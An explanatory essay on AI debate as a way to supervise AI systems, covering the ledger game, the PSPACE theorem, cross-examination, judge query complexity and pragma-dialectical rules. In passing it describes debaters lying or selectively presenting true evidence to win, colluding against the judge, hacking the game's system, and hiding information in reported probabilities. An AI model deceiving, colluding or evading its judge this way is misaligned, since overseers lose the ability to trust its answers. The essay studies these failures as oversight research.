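# Can the rules of a debate ensure that truthful answers win?

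## What it would mean for the rules alone to reward truth

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisor cannot answer, or even check, without help. Two systems argue for rival answers, a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner, and training rewards the system that won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They argued that a person giving feedback can often recognise a good result without being able to produce it, but that some answers have flaws too subtle for anyone to notice alone. A second system could point out such a flaw. Its criticism may also be flawed, so the first system replies, and the exchange continues until the remaining disagreement is small enough to judge.

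In the basic game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The reward is zero-sum, so one debater gains exactly what the other loses. Whether this game rewards truth depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues treat whether that holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

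The designer of a debate can set its rules but cannot simply order the debaters to be honest, because nobody can check whether they obey. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) treat choosing the rule that determines the winner as the key problem, because they expect the side that is right to generally have more and better arguments. The open question is whether good rules are enough to make true answers win when the debaters will say anything that helps them.

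### A ledger of 1,024 entries

A small case shows what success would look like. Alice claims that the 1,024 lines of a ledger add up to 50,700. The judge has time to read one line. So the rules make Alice split her claim: she states a subtotal for lines 1 to 512 and another for lines 513 to 1,024, and the two must add up to 50,700. Bob, who gets the reward if she loses, picks the half he disputes. Alice's subtotal for that half becomes her new claim, and she splits it in the same way. Each round halves the range, and since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, ten rounds leave a single line. The judge reads it. If it holds the number Alice last gave for it, she wins, and otherwise Bob does. (The ancestor of this game is an example in which Irving and colleagues have Alice count the primes below some enormous number, and the judge ends up testing one number for primality.)

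Suppose the lines do add up to 50,700. Alice can then state the true subtotals in every round. They always add up, so she never breaks the rule, and whichever half Bob picks, her claim about it is true. After ten rounds she is making a true claim about one line, so no sequence of choices by Bob can hurt her.

Now suppose the true total is 50,000, with 24,000 in the first half and 26,000 in the second. Alice needs two numbers that add up to 50,700, so at least one of them must be false. She can put the whole error in the first half, spread it over both, or overstate one half and understate the other, but she cannot get rid of it. Bob picks a half with a false subtotal, and Alice must then defend a false sum over a range half as long. After ten rounds the false claim is about a single line, and the judge catches it after doing ten additions and reading one number.

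The argument against the liar works only if the stated subtotals are binding. Without that rule, Alice can win with a false total. She claims 24,700 for the first half and 26,000 for the second, and Bob disputes the first. She then gives the true subtotals for its two quarters, 11,500 and 12,500, and answers truthfully from then on, so the last line matches. Her quarters add up to 24,000, not the 24,700 she claimed, but if nobody compares the two figures, she wins. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) blocks this move by making Alice lose at once if her answers for the parts do not yield the answer she gave for the whole one round before.

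Binding the numbers is still not quite enough. Suppose line 512 holds 700, and Alice describes her halves as "up to line 512" and "from line 512 on". She can count that line twice, report 24,000 and 26,700, and defend both figures as true. Bob can only challenge the split, so the rules must either allow that challenge or fix the ranges in advance, as the game above does.

A commitment is a statement that binds the debater who made it later in the debate. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, judge commitments critical to debate because consistency should usually be easier for the side that describes the world accurately. Irving and colleagues ran a game that shows how much one commitment can matter. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and an honest player and a liar, both choosing moves by computer search,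 took turns selecting the pixels. The honest player won 74.4% of games when the liar could vary the false digit during play, and 88.9% when the liar had to name it first. With four pixels the gap was wider, at 59.7% and 85.2%.

### The terms in which guarantees come

The rules of a debate, called its protocol, determine who may say what and when, what the judge may check, and who gets the reward. A strategy is a plan for what a debater says in every situation the protocol allows. For example, "State the true subtotals of whatever range Bob picks" is a strategy because it covers all 1,024 routes through the ledger. The judge may be a person, a model or, as in the ledger game, a mechanical procedure, but it must know less or be able to compute less than the debaters.

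A winning strategy wins whatever the opponent does. Alice has one when her total is true, and Bob has one when it is false. A dominant strategy does at least as well as any alternative against every opponent. Every winning strategy is dominant, because no alternative can do better than always winning. But a dominant strategy can still lose to an opponent who would also have beaten every alternative.

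A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only their own. In a zero-sum game, a player's expected payoff is the same in every Nash equilibrium. Kovařík and Carey build their model of debate on this standard result. But two equilibria with equal payoffs can still produce different answers.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first and the other picks the best reply to it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee of this kind, with Alice moving first. For every dishonest strategy Alice might choose, Bob has a reply that holds her payoff down, but which reply does so depends on her strategy. Li and colleagues consider this much weaker than a guarantee that honesty is dominant, and expect training to be less stable under it. In the ledger example, Bob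 can dispute a false half whichever liar he faces, whereas under a Stackelberg guarantee he might have to study each liar's habits before he had a plan.

In complexity theory, a protocol is complete if the defender of a true claim can always win, and sound if an opponent can always beat the defender of a false one. When chance is involved, both conditions are stated as probabilities. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires that an honest defender can get a true claim accepted with probability at least *c*, and that an honest opponent can keep the probability of a false claim being accepted to at most *s*, where *c* is above one half and *s* is below it. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between the two probabilities. In the ledger game, *c* is 1 and *s* is 0.

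### Three freedoms

Assuming that a debater is limited only by the protocol involves at least three separate assumptions, and a theorem may make one of them without making another.

One is the debaters' freedom to say anything. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, messages may be arbitrary strings, and only the judge's checking gives them any structure. If Alice sends subtotals that do not add up, or text that contains no subtotals at all, she loses. This freedom is harmless only if the judge can check some fact that the debaters cannot fake. As Irving and colleagues remark, debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Some models do not allow this freedom. In the simplest game that Kovařík and Carey study, debaters can make only true statements about features of the world. The reasoning is that an opponent would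 point out any lie, and the judge would test and penalise it.

The effect of assuming unlimited computing power depends on which side has it. A guarantee is stronger if the truth wins even against a liar with unlimited power, but weaker if the truthful side needs unlimited power, because real debaters may not be able to carry out the strategy that the proof relies on. In the 2018 proposal, both sides have unlimited power. In the 2023 protocols, the dishonest side can compute without limit, while the honest side needs only polynomial time, meaning an effort that grows moderately with the size of the problem. In the ledger game, Bob has to know which half is false, which he can easily work out by adding up the thousand numbers. If he could only guess, Alice could keep the whole error in one half each time, and he would follow it to the end only once in 1,024 debates.

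Another assumption is that debaters aim only to win. Such debaters lie whenever it helps them win, but the assumption also makes the designer's task much easier, because Bob exposes the false total only to get the reward. If he would rather see Alice succeed, he can dispute the correct half every time, and no rule about subtotals will stop him. Irving and colleagues raise an extreme version, in which a debater breaks into the system that runs the game and arranges for both sides to win forever.

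### True answers and honest statements

A debater can also pursue another goal and still win. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a protocol in which one debater reports a probability at each step of a computation. The judge, when called on, rejects a report only if it is off by more than a set margin. The debater can adjust its reports within that margin to pass the judge information about an unrelated matter. Each step reveals little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps while the verdict stays correct.

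A rule can reward true answers without rewarding honesty in everything a debater says. If Alice gives the correct total but falsely adds that three accountants have checked it, she still wins, because no part of the ledger game depends on that claim. One judge's prompt in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a work on reinforcement learning from AI feedback, comes close to rewarding only the answer. Under that prompt, the judge must decide solely on whether Alice's original solution to a problem is correct and ignore persuasive language. Her statements still matter in one respect, since a solution that cites an advanced result without proving it counts as incorrect. Irving and colleagues instead suggest that the judge might punish a misleading statement once the opponent has exposed it, even if the debate then fails to settle the original question.

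Honest statements do not guarantee a true answer either. In the digit game, neither player could lie about a pixel, yet when six pixels were shown, the player arguing for the wrong digit still won about one game in nine by choosing which true pixels to show.

Whether a debater is honest depends on what it believes. Experiments often assign one debater the wrong answer and call that debater the liar, but *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) objects that lying requires believing the claim to be false. A debater sincerely convinced of a wrong answer might argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the right one. The truth of the answer is therefore the safer standard for judging a protocol, because a designer with a ledger can check a total, while a debater's beliefs are much harder to determine.

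### Four claims of different strength

"Truth wins" can mean any of the following.

1. A truthful strategy exists that beats every opponent.
2. Every equilibrium gives the true answer.
3. Every debate that follows the rules ends in truth.
4. Trained systems actually become truthful.

A proof that truth can win does not rule out that falsehood can win too, though it is easy to write as if it did. Suppose the judge in the ledger game forgives a discrepancy of 1 in the final line. Alice still wins with the true total, whatever Bob does. But she also wins if she overstates the total by 1,024 and spreads the error evenly, one unit to a line, because whichever line the judge reads will pass. The altered game is complete, since a truthful winning strategy exists, but it is no longer sound, since it also has equilibria with false totals.

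With the exact check restored, every equilibrium gives the true total. If Alice named a false total even some of the time, she would win less often than she could by telling the truth, or Bob would gain by disputing a false half instead. Requiring every equilibrium to give the truth is roughly the standard that theorists now set. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) count a protocol as successful if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions, and Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting when optimal play always leads to an accurate answer. The best-known theorem in the field, which covers the large class of problems called PSPACE, is also about optimal play.

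Even in the ledger game, a false answer can win a debate in which both sides follow the rules. Suppose Alice has hidden her whole error in lines 1 to 512 and Bob disputes the other half. He has broken no rule, and the false total wins. A theory that relies mainly on rules of conduct, such as the pragma-dialectical account of critical discussion, therefore has to explain what following those rules ensures.

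The properties of the equilibria can't settle whether training produces truthful systems, because that also depends on the training process. OpenAI conceded in its announcement of the proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), that there was no guarantee of reaching optimal play or correct statements. Irving and colleagues describe one way training could fail. Both debaters learn to be honest and to catch lies. With no lies left to catch, they lose that skill, and then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. The proof for the ledger does not exclude this, because it assumes that Bob can still find the false half.

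## Truth as having a winning strategy

In the ledger game, Alice is sure to win exactly when her total is correct. Logicians linked truth to winning in this way decades before anyone proposed AI debate, and the best-known theorem about debate builds on the same idea.

### Logic as a game for two players

Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz rebuilt logic out of dialogues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) sets out the rules. A proponent states a formula, called the thesis, and an opponent attacks it. A player who has stated "A and B" must defend whichever half the other player picks, while a player who has stated "A or B" can choose which half to defend. To attack "if A, then B", a player states A, and the other must answer with B. The proponent may state an elementary claim (one with no logical parts) only if the opponent has already stated it. A player who runs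 out of moves loses.

A formula is valid exactly when its proponent has a winning strategy. A single win proves little, because the loser may have played badly. For example, an opponent of the thesis "A, and if A then A" might attack the second half. The proponent then states "if A then A", the opponent attacks that by stating A, and the proponent answers by repeating A. The opponent has no move left and loses. But the thesis isn't valid, since it is false whenever A is false. The opponent could have won by attacking the first half, because the proponent would then have had to state A before the opponent did, which the rules forbid.

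Which formulas pass this test depends on the rules. If the thesis is "A or not A", the proponent cannot state A at first and so has to defend "not A", which the opponent attacks by stating A. The rules for intuitionistic logic, which does not accept "A or not A" as a general law, let players answer only the latest open attack. An attack on "not A" has no defence, so the proponent loses. The rules for classical logic let the proponent answer the original attack again, this time with A, which the opponent has just stated, so the proponent wins.

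Unlike these dialogues, the games of Jaakko Hintikka, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* describes, depend on facts. A verifier tries to show that a sentence is true of a particular situation, and a falsifier tries to show that it is false. At "some x" the verifier picks a value for x, and at "every y" the falsifier picks one for y. The verifier chooses a side of an "or" and the falsifier chooses a side of an "and", while "not" makes them swap roles. Eventually only an elementary sentence is left, and the verifier wins if it is true. The original sentence is true exactly when the verifier has a winning strategy.

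Let x and y each be 0 or 1, with 1 standing for "true", and consider the sentence "for some x, for every y: x or y". The verifier chooses 1 for x. The falsifier can then choose 0 or 1 for y, but "x or y" holds either way, so the verifier has a winning strategy and the sentence is true.

In the game for "for some x, for every y: x equals y", the falsifier has a winning strategy, which is to write 1 if the verifier writes 0 and 0 if the verifier writes 1. The sentence is therefore false. It remains false even if the verifier wins a single play because the falsifier mistakenly copies the verifier's number.

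One of the two players always has a winning strategy in a game like this, as in any two-player game without draws that ends after a fixed number of moves and lets both players see every earlier move. Ernst Zermelo knew this in 1913. This guarantee fails when moves are hidden. If the falsifier writes a number and the verifier has to match it without seeing it, neither player can be sure of winning. This matters for debate design because Irving and colleagues suggest simultaneous statements to stop either side from gaining by its place in the order. They note that Nash equilibria then have to replace optimal play.

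### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues turn the logicians' idea into a theorem about supervision by replacing the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If a debater can give the judge a proof, the judge can settle a larger class, NP, which contains the questions where every "yes" has a short proof that is easy to check. One example is whether a long list of conditions can all be true at once, since a debater can prove that they can by supplying values that satisfy them.

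With one debater, the answer is "yes" if the judge accepts some statement x. With an opponent who replies, the answer is "yes" if there is some x such that the judge accepts the pair (x, y) for every reply y. Each further statement adds another "some" or "every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that an algorithm can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time. PSPACE contains all of NP, and complexity theorists expect it to be much larger. It includes the question of who wins a turn-limited game of Go on a board of any size, and the result of running a deterministic simulation for exponentially many steps.

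For any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps provably gives the right answer.

Its two-sentence proof relies on a textbook result that every PSPACE question can be rewritten as a quantified Boolean formula. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved this result in the 1970s (Fortnow, 2005, *Beyond NP*). Such a formula is a sentence like the two above, with more variables and a longer condition at the end. Alice and Bob then play Hintikka's game, in which Alice fills in the "some" variables, Bob fills in the "every" variables, and the judge checks whether the values satisfy the condition.

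It holds for much the same reason that the ledger game works. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states. If it ever answers "yes", it does so within 2^m steps, since a program that returns to an earlier state repeats itself forever. Alice claims that the program gets from its starting state to "yes". She splits this claim in two by writing down the state halfway through, and Bob disputes one half. They then do the same with the disputed half, and after m rounds a single step is left for the judge to check. With 100 bits of memory the program might run for about 10³⁰ steps, but the debate takes only 100 rounds. Each midpoint Alice writes down corresponds to a "some" in the formula, and each choice Bob makes corresponds to an "every".

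Debate with such a judge can't go beyond PSPACE either. An algorithm can determine which side wins under optimal play by searching the tree of all possible debates one branch at a time, storing only the current branch. This takes a lot of time but only polynomial memory.

This mathematics is much older than AI debate. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer defined a machine with two kinds of branching. At an existential branch, the machine accepts if at least one continuation accepts, and at a universal branch, only if all of them do. They proved that such machines, given polynomial time, solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. Fortnow explains the result as a game in which two players take turns writing down bits and a polynomial-time judge then names the winner. Li and colleagues credit the 1981 work with the idea of provers of unlimited power trying to convince a limited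 judge. Irving and colleagues added the proposal to train AI systems as the players. They call the complexity results analogies only, and do not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

The judge in the theorem sees a single debate, which is one path through an enormous tree of possible debates. But the dialogue about "A, and if A then A" showed that winning once is not the same as having a winning strategy. Irving and colleagues answer that a path chosen by strong opponents is evidence about the rest of the tree, just as one game between two Go professionals helps an amateur tell who is better. How reliable this inference is depends on how well the loser played. The theorem assumes that both sides play optimally, which makes the inference perfect.

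### Cross-examining a copy

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced cross-examination, a rule that makes debate even more powerful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) report that debate with this rule can decide every question in NEXP, the class of questions where a "yes" may need an exponentially long proof, far too long to recite in a debate.

Alice can exploit such a proof by making it up as she goes along. Suppose she claims that the conditions "the switch is on" and "the switch is off" can both hold. If Bob disputes the first, she answers that the switch is on, and if he disputes the second, she answers that it is off. In either debate, her answer satisfies the disputed condition, and the judge never sees the contradiction.

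Now suppose the judge asks a copy of Alice whether the switch is on, without telling it which condition Bob disputes. If the copy always gives the same answer, one of the two conditions fails, and Bob wins by disputing that one. The same method works with exponentially many switches. If a condition involves three of them, the judge asks three separate copies about one switch each. Their answers then behave like entries in a fixed document, so cross-examination can commit Alice to a document too long to write out. A designer can run as many copies of a program as the protocol requires, which is impossible with a human witness.

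Copies also help when chance is involved. The halving argument works only for deterministic programs. If each step of a simulation includes some noise, Alice can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible while the final result is wildly improbable. Irving and colleagues left this problem open. In the 2023 protocol, which Holland and colleagues analyse, Alice no longer chooses the noise and reports only the probability that the next bit is 1. Each debater then gets a random number between 0 and 1 from an independent copy of the other debater. The protocol adds the two numbers, keeps the fractional part, and sets the bit to 1 if that part is no larger than Alice's probability. As long as one of the numbers is random and independent of the other, the result is random too, and neither side can steer it.

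### How much of the debate the judge must read

A polynomial-time judge may still have to read a very long debate, which would take a human a lot of time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) therefore study debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect to decide correctly. The bits can come from the input or from anything the debaters wrote.

A computation can be expressed as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Two players can debate the circuit's output by playing Hintikka's game on it. They start at the final gate and walk back towards the input. At each gate, one player picks which incoming wire to follow, and whether the gate is an "and" or an "or" determines which player picks. The judge reads the whole path and then looks up one input bit, so the judge reads about as many bits as the circuit has layers.

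The other way is a form of cross-examination. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, Alice's value for it and her values for its two inputs, which is log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates. For a circuit with a million gates in 1,000 layers, the walk takes about 1,000 bits and cross-examination takes about 23.

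Their main theorem applies the same trick to the judge. In any debate of the 2018 kind, the judge performs a polynomial-time computation on the transcript. In the modified debate, Alice also writes out that computation, Bob points to a faulty step, and a new judge checks only that step. The new judge can therefore decide any problem in PSPACE with a number of queries proportional to log *n*, for an input of *n* bits. Conversely, any problem that a judge can decide with so few queries lies in PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger class in which the algorithm also gets a polynomial-size hint that depends only on the length of the input.

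Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, but that figure is the lower bound. A judge who makes ℓ queries, each depending on the answers so far, can reach at most about 2^ℓ different positions, so a question that depends on all million bits needs about 20. Letting the judge choose queries at random saves at most about three. The upper bound depends on the size of the original judge's circuit. If that circuit has *n*² gates, where *n* is the input length, it has a trillion gates here and the bound is 43 queries, which is still few for an input of a million bits.

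Only the judge does less work, however. Alice may have to write out a trillion values, and Bob has to find the wrong one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited power and leave open whether the result holds without that assumption. The proof also requires both debaters to know the judge's circuit, since Alice writes out every step of it. Nobody has such a circuit for a human judge, and the paper lists judges with unknown workings, such as large language models, as another open problem.

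### What optimal play leaves open

Optimal play determines who wins but not what the debaters say along the way, because a debater who is bound to lose has no reason to prefer one move over another. In the game for "x equals y", the verifier loses whether it writes 0 or 1, so both moves are optimal. In a debate in ordinary language, the optimal moves for a debater who is bound to lose include admitting the error, telling an elaborate lie and saying something irrelevant.

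Real debaters don't play perfectly, which gives the losing side a reason to prefer lies. Irving and colleagues compare this to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight. The fight worsens the player's expected final score but raises the chance of winning, which is all that counts. A misleading argument might do the same for a debater. They suggest that the judge could award a score between −1 and 1 instead of only naming a winner, so that debaters have a reason to avoid gambles that lower their score on average, although the judge would then have to supply more information.

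Holland and colleagues point out that the winning side usually has some freedom too in choosing which correct claims to present, how to frame them and how to order them.

The theorem gives a reason to expect true answers if debaters can choose which answer to defend, as in the 2018 proposal, because Alice can avoid the losing side by opening with the truth. If an experimenter assigns her the false answer, she no longer has that option, and the theorem gives no reason to expect her to be honest in the rest of the debate.

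Irving and colleagues' argument depends on a broader claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The theorem does not address this claim, because it assumes both sides have unlimited computing power, so the effort each needs makes no difference. The theorem can therefore be true even if lying is easy in practice, for instance if Alice can produce a false argument with little effort and Bob cannot find its flaw in any reasonable time.

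The claim might also hold where the theorem does not apply. Irving and colleagues built a website on which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who can't see it. Each may reveal one pixel to the judge. Suppose Alice truthfully points out the cat's green eye, and Bob replies that it is a blade of grass. Alice can answer that grass would continue above or below that spot, and Bob then needs another lie that fits the pixels around it. In informal play, Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult once the players knew the game. This is some evidence for the claim, but the games were between people, on an easy subject, and were not a formal experiment.

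If the claim is true, Irving and colleagues hope for three more things. In every Nash equilibrium, both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Training would find something close to such an equilibrium and stay there. The resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures. None of these follows from the theorem. The first is false in the theorem's own game if the sides are fixed, because the debater on the losing side can lie in equilibrium.

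### The argument from the theorem to truthful debaters

For a question in PSPACE and a suitable protocol, the side defending the true answer has a winning strategy. Getting from there to AI systems that give true answers takes at least six further premises:

1. The starting points on which the debaters agree are true.
2. The arguments that the truthful side needs are available to it.
3. The debate is long enough to reach a point that the judge can settle.
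4. The truthful side can compute its moves.
5. The judge decides the last dispute correctly.
6. Training finds the winning strategy.

If the first five conditions hold, a debater who plays the winning strategy for the true answer wins. If the sixth also holds, systems trained to win will tend to give true answers. The first five hold by assumption in the theorem's setting, where the judge has the exact question and makes no mistakes, and the debaters can write any message and compute anything. The theorem does not address training.

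Agreed starting points matter because a judge normally accepts whatever neither debater disputes. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters accept three statements and disagree about a fourth, and the judge can check, without understanding the terms, whether the fourth follows from the others. That check establishes only that the fourth is true if the other three are. Lorenzen's proponent is in the same position, since every elementary claim in a winning defence is one the opponent has already granted. If both debaters share a false belief, play that looks truthful can lead to a false conclusion.

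The formula "for some x, for every y: x or y" shows how the defender of a true claim can lose when an argument is unavailable. The formula is true because the verifier can win by setting x to 1. If the protocol only lets the verifier choose 0, the falsifier wins by setting y to 0. The formula is still true, but the verifier can no longer make the only move that proves it. A debater who lacks access to a decisive document can lose in the same way while defending a true answer.

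Irving and colleagues use an example about where to go on vacation to show that the length of a debate can change who wins. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who hears only the first two statements picks Bali, one who hears three picks Alaska, and one who hears all four picks Bali. For questions that can't be settled within the limit, Irving and colleagues propose rewarding a debater who says so and can defend that claim. But if the judge accepts the claim too readily, the best strategy would be to answer every question with "nobody can know".

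The premise that the truthful debater can compute its moves is hard to satisfy, although the theorem makes it look like the easiest. A formula with 100 variables, each 0 or 1, has about 10³⁰ possible plays, and in the worst case no known method finds the right moves without a search of roughly that order. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, doubt that any AI system will solve the hardest cases even of NP problems, since all physical computers seem to face much the same limits. They expect AI's advantage over people to lie more in what it has learned about the world. If they are right, the theorem models superior computation when it should model superior knowledge, and its truthful debater has powers that no real one will have.

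A wrong verdict on one final position can be enough to reverse the result. The formula "x or y" has four final positions. If the judge misreads only the one where x is 1 and y is 0, a falsifier who knows of the error can win every time by writing 0 for y.

Lechner and colleagues observe that a winning strategy can exist without a learner being able to find it. The theorem assumes that both debaters know the judge's rule, but systems in training have to infer it from the verdicts they receive, one debate at a time.

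## What the rules of a critical discussion secure

The argument from the PSPACE theorem to truthful debaters starts from the premise that whatever both sides accept is true. The best-known rules for human argument do not rely on that premise, and philosophers have disputed for more than thirty years whether the rules can work without it. The rules belong to pragma-dialectics, a theory that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst set out in *Speech Acts in Argumentative Discussions* (1984) and revised in *Argumentation, Communication, and Fallacies* (1992) and *A Systematic Theory of Argumentation* (2004). Lumer (2006), in *Pragma-Dialectics And The Function Of Argumentation*, called it the most discussed approach in the field and criticised nearly every part of it.

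### Four stages and ten rules

Pragma-dialecticians study argument as a way of resolving a difference of opinion. A protagonist defends a standpoint and an antagonist questions it. They resolve their difference "on the merits" if they come to agree on whether the standpoint is acceptable, and agree because of how it stood up to criticism. A critical discussion is the model of an exchange that achieves this. In *Argumentation Theory*, van Eemeren (2018) divides it into four stages.

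In the confrontation stage, the parties make their disagreement explicit. The antagonist only has to doubt the standpoint, not claim its opposite. In the opening stage, the parties settle who defends what, which rules apply and which starting points they will take for granted. If Alice proposes a starting point, Bob can accept it, refuse it, or accept it on condition that she accepts another from him. A refusal may lead to a smaller discussion about that starting point. In the argumentation stage, the protagonist presents arguments and the antagonist raises questions and objections. In the concluding stage, either the protagonist withdraws the standpoint or the antagonist withdraws the doubt.

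Unlike an AI debate, a critical discussion has no judge. The parties decide for themselves how it ended, and if they can't agree on that, their disagreement remains. They may reopen the question later from different starting points.

Ten rules govern their conduct. Van Eemeren and Garssen (2023), in *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited*, give the latest wording, which comes to this:

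1. Neither party may stop the other from stating a standpoint or doubting one.
2. Anyone who states a standpoint must defend it on request.
3. An attack must concern the standpoint that the other party really stated.
4. A defence must consist of arguments, and they must bear on the standpoint.
5. The parties must answer for premises they leave unspoken, and may not foist unspoken premises on each other.
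6. Nobody may pretend that the parties have agreed on a starting point, or deny one that they did agree on.
7. Reasoning that a party spells out in full must be logically valid.
8. Other reasoning must follow a suitable pattern, such as analogy or appeal to an expert, and apply it correctly.
9. If the defence fails, the protagonist must give up the standpoint. If it succeeds, the antagonist must give up the doubt.
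10. The parties must speak clearly and may not misread each other on purpose.

A fallacy is any move that breaks one of these rules. Textbooks used to treat fallacies mainly as errors of logic, which only rule 7 covers. Van Eemeren and Garssen show what the wider definition adds by distinguishing kinds of fallacious appeal to authority. A speaker who says "take it from me" to avoid defending a claim breaks rule 2. One who defends it only by citing their own qualifications breaks rule 4, and one who cites an expert in the wrong field breaks rule 8.

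The rules apply to what the parties say, whatever they privately believe. A statement creates a public commitment that the other side can question and rely on, much as Bob relies on Alice's subtotals in the ledger game. Garssen and van Laar (2010), in *A pragma-dialectical response to objectivist epistemic challenges*, trace this focus on statements to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people can criticise a theory only once somebody has put it into words. Under these rules, the parties need not believe what they claim. Lumer, in *The Epistemic Inferiority of Pragma-Dialectics*, counts this against the theory, but it matters little to a designer who wants true answers more than sincere debaters.

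### Two tests for a rule

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst require a rule to have both problem validity, meaning that it helps resolve differences of opinion, and conventional validity, meaning that the people involved accept it.

The case for problem validity is theoretical and goes rule by rule. The parties need rule 1, for example, because if one can silence the other, they may never find out what they disagree about. They need rule 3 because if the antagonist attacks a standpoint nobody holds, the real one goes untested.

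Lumer objects that nobody has shown these rules to be the best means to that end, and that they are almost certainly not the best way to produce agreement. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a professional mediator could find out which party gives way more easily and then work on that one. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst reject such tricks, and Lumer infers that they care about rational belief as well as agreement but did not build their theory around it. Botting, who defends them, thinks this concern is obvious because they always ask for resolution on the merits, which in his view already brings in a standard for using reason well. But the phrase leaves open how good the merits have to be, and the better of two arguments can still rest on a mistake that both parties make.

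Conventional validity has to be tested by experiment. Between 1996 and 2008, van Eemeren, Garssen and Bert Meuffels had people rate moves in short dialogues on a scale from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). The moves included 24 kinds of fallacy, along with similar-looking moves that broke no rule. Direct threats averaged 1.86 and abusive personal attacks 2.91, while their counterparts that broke no rule averaged 5.41 and 5.29. Only one kind of fallacy, the retort that the other party is no better ("tu quoque"), scored above the midpoint of 4, at 4.45. Some of the tests were repeated with respondents from other countries, including Spain and Indonesia.

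This is good evidence that ordinary people disapprove of the same moves as the theorists, at least when the violation is blatant. The experiments did not try to measure whether the moves people approve of lead to the truth. They also covered only rules 1, 2, 8 and 9, which leaves out rule 6, on starting points, and most of the dispute about truth concerns starting points.

### What the rules need from the people who follow them

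In *Reconstructing Argumentative Discourse* (1993), van Eemeren and Grootendorst, with Sally Jackson and Scott Jacobs, added "higher-order conditions", which Hicks (1997) examines in *Subjectivity and Governance in Procedural Theories of Argument*. The second-order conditions require arguers to be able to reason validly and weigh several lines of argument at once. Arguers must also be willing to listen, to change their minds when an opinion fails under criticism, and to take no personal interest in who turns out to be right. The third-order conditions require a social and political setting that leaves people free to argue. Rule 1 is of little use, for example, to an employee who will lose her job if she contradicts her boss.

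These conditions amount to a concession that rules of conduct are not enough. Hicks writes that no procedure will work if the parties lack the right attitude. He hopes that taking part in critical discussions will itself make people more open to criticism, but he complains that pragma-dialecticians tend to assume that ideal arguers exist when they ought to explain how people become them.

AI debate deliberately breaks one of the second-order conditions. A debater rewarded for winning has an interest in the outcome, and its training need not make it willing to change its mind. The designer has to use the reward to produce the conduct that van Eemeren and Grootendorst expect from a debater's character. Rule 9 is easy to enforce, because a judge can declare the protagonist beaten whether or not the protagonist admits it. Rule 10 is harder to enforce, because it forbids deliberately misreading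 an opponent, and a judge with only a transcript may be unable to tell a deliberate misreading from an honest one.

Human arguers want to win too, and the theory has accounted for this since the late 1990s. Van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser introduced the concept of strategic manoeuvring, in which a party tries to be reasonable and to prevail at the same time. It can happen at every stage. A party may frame the disagreement conveniently, propose starting points that favour its side, select the arguments that will be best received and press for the most favourable conclusion. These moves are legitimate unless they break a rule, in which case the manoeuvring "derails" into a fallacy.

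Fallacies are often hard to tell from fair moves, and arguers have reason to blur the difference. Van Eemeren and Garssen report experiments in which people judged a threat less harshly when it could pass for friendly advice. An abusive personal attack also seemed less unreasonable when its target had been posing as an authority, because it resembled a fair attempt to expose a false expert. So people who reject a blatant fallacy can miss the same fallacy when it looks like a fair move. Whether a move is fair also depends on context. Asking whether a witness is reliable is proper in a criminal trial but may be out of place in an academic debate.

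Even if a judge caught every disguised fallacy, a determined debater could still do much to defend a false answer, because no rule forbids choosing convenient starting points.

### How to agree on a falsehood

In another version of the ledger example, the ledger holds a shop's accounts. Alice claims that the shop's sales last year came to 50,700. Bob doubts it, so she agrees to defend the figure. Both believe that the ledger lists every sale and nothing else, and they adopt this as a starting point. Alice argues that the lines add up to 50,700. Bob asks for her subtotals, adds up the lines himself and finds no mistake. He then withdraws his doubt, as rule 9 requires.

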